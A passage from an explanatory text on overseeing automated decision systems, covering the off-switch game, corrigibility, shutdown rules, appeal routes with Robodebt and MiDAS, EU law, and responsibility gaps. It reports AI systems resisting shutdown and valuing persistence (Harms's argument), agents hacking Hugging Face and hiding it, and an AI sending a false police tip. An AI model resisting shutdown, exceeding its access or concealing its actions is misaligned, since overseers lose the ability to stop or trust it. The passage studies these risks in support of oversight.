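The limit also depends on p, the system's confidence that the action is good. If the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is worthwhile only while e is below 1 − p.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
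|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A system that is 99% confident gains almost nothing from deferring, even to a perfect judge. If its confidence is justified, little is lost when it acts, but an overconfident system will ignore people in the cases where they most need to stop it.

The hospital's doctors stop 60% of unsafe discharges and 5% of safe ones. With the original chances of 0.6 that a discharge is safe and 0.4 that it is unsafe, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10, or 4.1. An agent should therefore defer, even though the doctors miss 40% of unsafe discharges.

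The model assumes that the system aims to satisfy the person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. An agent that optimises only for free beds has no such uncertainty, since it can already predict that a discharge frees a bed. Switching it off gives it no information it can use and reduces the number of beds it can free. The model also assumes that the system has an accurate estimate of how often the person judging its proposals errs, that asking takes no time, and that the person decides without pressure from the system. It covers a single decision, whereas a real agent might learn over many decisions how to phrase its proposals so that people approve them.

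Training may undermine the assumption about goals. In an interview summarised by Wilbin, the researcher Max Harms argues that nearly every training run also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. If so, a model could come to value continuing to run for its own sake, and uncertainty about what people want would not be enough to make it defer to them.

### Requiring a system to accept shutdown

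Researchers call a system corrigible if it remains open to correction, modification and shutdown. Nayebi (2026) uses a definition whose first condition is that the system willingly shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button. In the off-switch game, corrigible behaviour depends on the system's uncertainty. Potham (2025) instead describes a system whose basic goal is deference, so that it accepts shutdown unconditionally and tries to increase people's ability to understand and control it.

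Making deference the basic goal solves the problem of the overconfident system, but not the problem of omitted values. According to Wilbin, Harms wants deference to be the only objective, with no moral values alongside it. Such an agent would stop whenever the hospital told it to. It would also send a patient home to an empty house if the bed manager told it to, unless it noticed that the manager had overlooked something. The hospital would still need limits, reviewers and an oversight body to decide what the agent should do while it is running.

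In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), models must never resist correction or shutdown, and any violation of the code counts as a failure. An agent that avoided being stopped so it could finish its task would therefore have failed. If Microsoft's training reflects this rule, it would remove one of the rewards for persistence that worry Harms.

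The code's requirement applies regardless of how confident the model is or how often the person errs. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that users and the businesses deploying the models cannot override the code's red lines, and that any agents a model delegates work to must also obey shutdown instructions. Stopping one agent achieves little if the agents working for it continue. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July and had at times tried to hide what they had done.

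Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and plans to use the revised version in developing models from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it. The rule also covers only shutdown by authorised people, so each organisation has to decide who is authorised and how a model can recognise them. If the hospital authorised only senior managers, its agent could ignore a nurse who told it to stop without breaking the rule.

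A hospital that uses such a model should still be able to stop it without its cooperation. The operator can withdraw the agent's access to patient records and transport bookings, and should do the same for every helper agent and queued task. Drills should include an agent instructed to keep working, because testing only with cooperative agents doesn't show whether the operator can stop one that resists.

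## Appeals by the people affected, and who is responsible

Limits, overrides and stops usually depend on somebody inside an organisation noticing that something is wrong. With an appeal, the correction starts from outside, when the person affected by a decision asks someone with the power to change it to reconsider. A complaint to somebody without that power is not an appeal, though it may be useful evidence.

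### What appeals catch and whom they miss

Appeals bring in facts that the organisation lacks. For example, a patient may know that the lift in her building is broken when neither the scheduler nor the ward doctor has that information. People who appeal can also question assumptions that everyone inside the organisation shares, such as that the law allows a particular way of calculating a debt. Reviewers who check only whether staff applied a formula correctly will not discover that the formula is unlawful.

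Many people with good grounds never appeal. Some don't know there was a decision to object to. Others cannot spare the time or pay for advice, and someone who depends on a benefit, an employer or a nurse may be afraid of causing trouble. Suppose 16 unsafe discharges get past the hospital's doctors each week. If a notice reaches 80% of those patients, half of the patients it reaches understand it in time, and half of those who understand it dare to object, about three will appeal. Reaching every patient would add fewer than one appeal a week, whereas removing the fear would add about three. The hospital could therefore let a relative, a nurse or a porter appeal on a patient's behalf. It would still need its random telephone calls, because the patients least able to object may be the ones most at risk at home.

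### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt programme, people appealed and won, but the programme continued. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reconstructed what happened, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview at length.

The programme averaged people's earnings, although the law based benefits on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Previously, when the government compared tax and benefit records and found a discrepancy, an officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016, the Department of Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week.

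The letters shifted the burden of proof to recipients. If they didn't explain the discrepancy, the system would average their income and could add a 10% penalty to the resulting debt. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have predicted that most would get an averaged debt by default. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had an averaged debt, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

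Officials had plenty of warnings. The table draws on the inquiry's overview and a summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that calculations would not change |
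| 2014 | An internal analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amounts | Work on the proposal sped up |
| December 2016 | The media reported wrong debts and a young man's suicide | The government attacked its critics and continued |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the programme | Officials misled the Ombudsman, whose report ministers then cited as proof of legality |
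| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it was insufficient evidence of a debt | The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that the law did not permit averaging | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero just before the hearing, so the court had nothing to decide. The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) describes this as deliberately gaming the challenge. The department cancelled Amato's debt too, but that case continued because the government would not pay interest on the money it had taken. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence.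 The government settled with Amato, and the court declared that averaging was not enough. On 19 November 2019, more than 32 months after the tribunal's ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. De Graaf's figure of more than A$1 billion in repayments probably combines refunds with cancelled debts and compensation. Estimates of how many people received unlawful debts also vary. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry, puts the number at about 433,000, while the minister Bill Shorten gave about 526,000 in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, or A$3,800 each on average. According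 to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the programme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from Robodebt.

### The missing path from appeals to the system

When the tribunal overturned a debt, the department complied with the ruling for that person, usually by looking for better evidence of their income, but it kept averaging other recipients' income. The official who ran internal reviews admitted that they had never read the March 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so other recipients could not use them. An appeal to the second level would have made the argument public, as The Canberra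 Times' *Like reading your own obituary* notes, but the department never made one.

The departments lacked a requirement to send any ruling against the method itself to someone who could halt the programme. That person would then have had to appeal or stop averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the inquiry's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising significant cases with senior officers.

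An escalation path to senior officers might not have been enough, because some already knew. The department's chief lawyer had received a summary of the March ruling by May 2017. The path also needed to reach someone with no stake in the programme's savings. Publishing the rulings would have helped too, since lawyers and journalists could have found them without the department's cooperation.

Michigan's unemployment agency made similar mistakes with a system called MiDAS, which it introduced in 2013. MiDAS also spread people's earnings evenly over time, and it treated a failure to answer its questionnaires as evidence of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, and a person who never saw the accusation could not appeal in time. The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff and found that 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589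 findings that involved staff to some extent, 44% were wrong. Staff involvement may have reduced errors, although staff may also have received different kinds of case.

### Designing an appeal route

An appeal route starts with a notice, which should reach the person before the decision takes effect. The notice should mention the system's part in the decision and offer a way to object by telephone or in person. If the person does not reply, the organisation should check whether the notice arrived instead of treating silence as agreement.

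The notice also has to give reasons that the person can dispute. A patient who is told "Our records show that your daughter is at home" can answer that her daughter is away until Monday, but "Your readiness score is 93" gives her nothing specific to correct. Robodebt's debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could hardly tell what to challenge.

The reviewer should make a fresh decision rather than only check whether the first one was reasonable. In Australia, a tribunal that reviews a government decision "stands in the shoes" of the original decision-maker and can consider new evidence. The tribunal is cheaper and faster than a court, and it reviews social security decisions for free. Even so, between July 2023 and May 2024 the median case against Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, took 16 weeks.

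With waits that long, the organisation usually has to suspend the decision until the appeal is decided. Robodebt debtors could lose part of their current benefits or their tax refunds, and the Royal Commission recommended that the agency generally stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it. The hospital estimates that a night's stay costs £300 and an unsafe discharge costs £5,000, so keeping a patient for an extra night while a reviewer considers her appeal is worthwhile if at least one appeal in 17 is justified.

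Some patients may appeal only to gain another night, so the answer has to come quickly. Medicare, the US insurance scheme, already lets patients who think their hospital is sending them home too soon ask an independent organisation for a fast review. The reviewer normally decides within a day of receiving the information it needs. Patients who ask by the day of discharge can generally stay until the decision without paying for the extra time.

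A set number of similar successful appeals should trigger a review of the whole system. Suppose the hospital normally upholds an average of one appeal a month about missing home-care records, and a software fault would raise that average to five. If four successful appeals in a month trigger a review, chance will trigger a review in about 2% of months without a fault. A fault would trigger a review within one month about 73% of the time and within two months about 93%.

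The threshold should be lower if few people appeal. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that only 0.2% of patients who were denied care appeal. If the same share of people with wrong decisions appeal, four successes could represent 2,000 wrong decisions. A ruling that the method is unlawful should trigger a review on its own, because the ruling applies to everyone in the same position. Cases that the organisation settles or drops should also count as successes. Otherwise, it could avoid a review by giving in to each person with a strong case, as the department did with Masterton.

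The review should go to the oversight body, which can stop the system, and should cover the people who did not appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that agencies report to senior executives every quarter on how often the tribunal overturns their decisions and how often they settle. None of the four agencies it investigated had a public strategy for learning from these cases.

An organisation may reasonably think that a tribunal is wrong. In October 2024 Australia's Department of Social Services announced that it would recalculate some old debts by its own reading of the law, despite a tribunal decision that cast doubt on its method. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) explains that the debts came from income apportionment, an unlawful calculation that officials had used for more than 5.3 million debts. A test case went to the full Federal Court, where two judges,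 a majority, generally accepted the department's remedy. The department's view turned out to have merit, but only a court could settle the matter for everyone.

### Rights under European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make the contract exception easier to use.

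The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, which the EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ after receiving such a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

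According to the law firm Michalsons, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, by Boardman and Lölfing, explains that Article 22 therefore applies to the scoring agency. Otherwise, OQ could have been left with a lender that did not know how the score was produced and an agency that knew but did not have to explain. The court sent the case back to Germany for a decision on whether a national exemption applied.

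According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the ruling was the court's first interpretation of Article 22. The ruling makes it harder to escape the law by adding a clerk who nearly always follows the score, but it does not specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case also involved two separate companies, so applying the same reasoning to a hospital whose own doctors almost always accept the scheduler's list would go beyond the ruling.

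In 2025 the court strengthened the right to reasons in a case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a company must explain to a person, in terms they can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives more specific rights to people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. A person, not an algorithm, must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation, must receive written reasons for the most serious decisions, and can request a human review. The platform must reply to that request within two weeks. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the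 system or ceasing to use it, whereas Robodebt had no requirement that a fault found in one case be fixed across the system.

Member states had to put these rules into national law by 2 December 2026, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). In countries without a national law, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, though Article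 22 of the GDPR still applies. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

### Does human involvement make decisions seem fairer?

These laws are based on the assumption that people want a human involved. In a 2022 study, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between different ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They thought the fairest option was a human review in which they could take part.

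In a 2023 experiment, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a loan decision made by an algorithm and separately varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest it. Explanations made people rate the information as fairer, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. Having a person watch the system in the background may therefore build less trust than having one who must listen to objections.

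Both studies used imagined decisions, so they do not show how someone would react to losing a real loan. Perceived fairness is also a poor test of an appeal route. In a 2020 experiment, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this affected their ratings more than being told the algorithm was strongly biased against certain groups. A hospital could raise its fairness ratings by employing a sympathetic reviewer who never changes a decision, so it should also measure how many wrong decisions the appeals correct.

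### The responsibility gap

An appeal can correct a decision without settling who should answer for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We hold people responsible for what they can control and foresee. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can predict everything it will do after it has learned from experience. The machine itself cannot take responsibility, so if it does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

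One reply is that the people who design, deploy and operate a machine remain responsible for what it does because they chose to use something they could not fully predict. On this view, Anthropic is responsible for the false tip Claude sent to the Philadelphia police because it let the model act on randomly selected websites, even though nobody at the company told it to send the tip. Similarly, someone who lets a dog run loose near a road is responsible if it causes a crash, even if nobody could have known which car it would run in front of.

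This reply works better for compensation than for blame. A company can owe compensation for a kind of harm it knowingly risked, even if each of its engineers was careful. Blaming an individual usually requires showing that they did something wrong, and when 50 people each made a small and reasonable contribution, perhaps none of them did.

Robodebt's formula did not learn, and its errors were so predictable that an internal analysis had found them before the scheme started, so it is not an example of the gap Matthias described. Responsibility was hard to assign because knowledge and authority were spread across two departments and some officials hid what they knew. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally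 misleading officials preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It referred nobody to prosecutors because it did not have enough evidence that would be admissible in a criminal court.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different problem, in which people find someone to blame too easily. The human nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, where public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

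Both the safety driver and the company were at fault when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver was looking at a phone, and Uber had relied on a person to stay alert while a machine did nearly all the driving. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against their growing complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

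A ward doctor with only 2.4 minutes for each recommendation could end up in a similar position, because the doctor will sign every discharge but miss most of the unsafe recommendations.

### Naming who answers

The responsibility gap is a reason to name people before a system goes into use, since it may be impossible to find a responsible person afterwards. The moral crumple zone is a reason to match each duty to the power to carry it out. The hospital could assign responsibility like this:

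| What went wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The objective counted only beds | The oversight body, which approved it |
| The doctor had 2.4 minutes for each patient | The owner, who set the staffing |
| One ward's home-care records never reached the scheduler | The operator, from the time the pattern was visible |
| The doctor had time to check but ignored a daughter's warning | The doctor |
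| Four similar appeals succeeded and nobody reviewed the system | The manager in charge of appeals |
| The oversight body received those appeals and did nothing | The oversight body |

An "AI responsibility officer" who cannot stop the scheduler or change its staffing would be another person blamed for failures they could not prevent. If a large committee shared every duty, each member could blame the others, so the committee should record how each member voted.

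The hospital as a whole should answer the patient's appeal, correct the decision and pay any compensation. She should not have to work out which row of the table applies, because she was not there when the hospital chose the objective and cannot see the staffing rota or the software contract. Once the hospital has settled her appeal, it can decide who inside was at fault and recover money from the supplier if the software was faulty.
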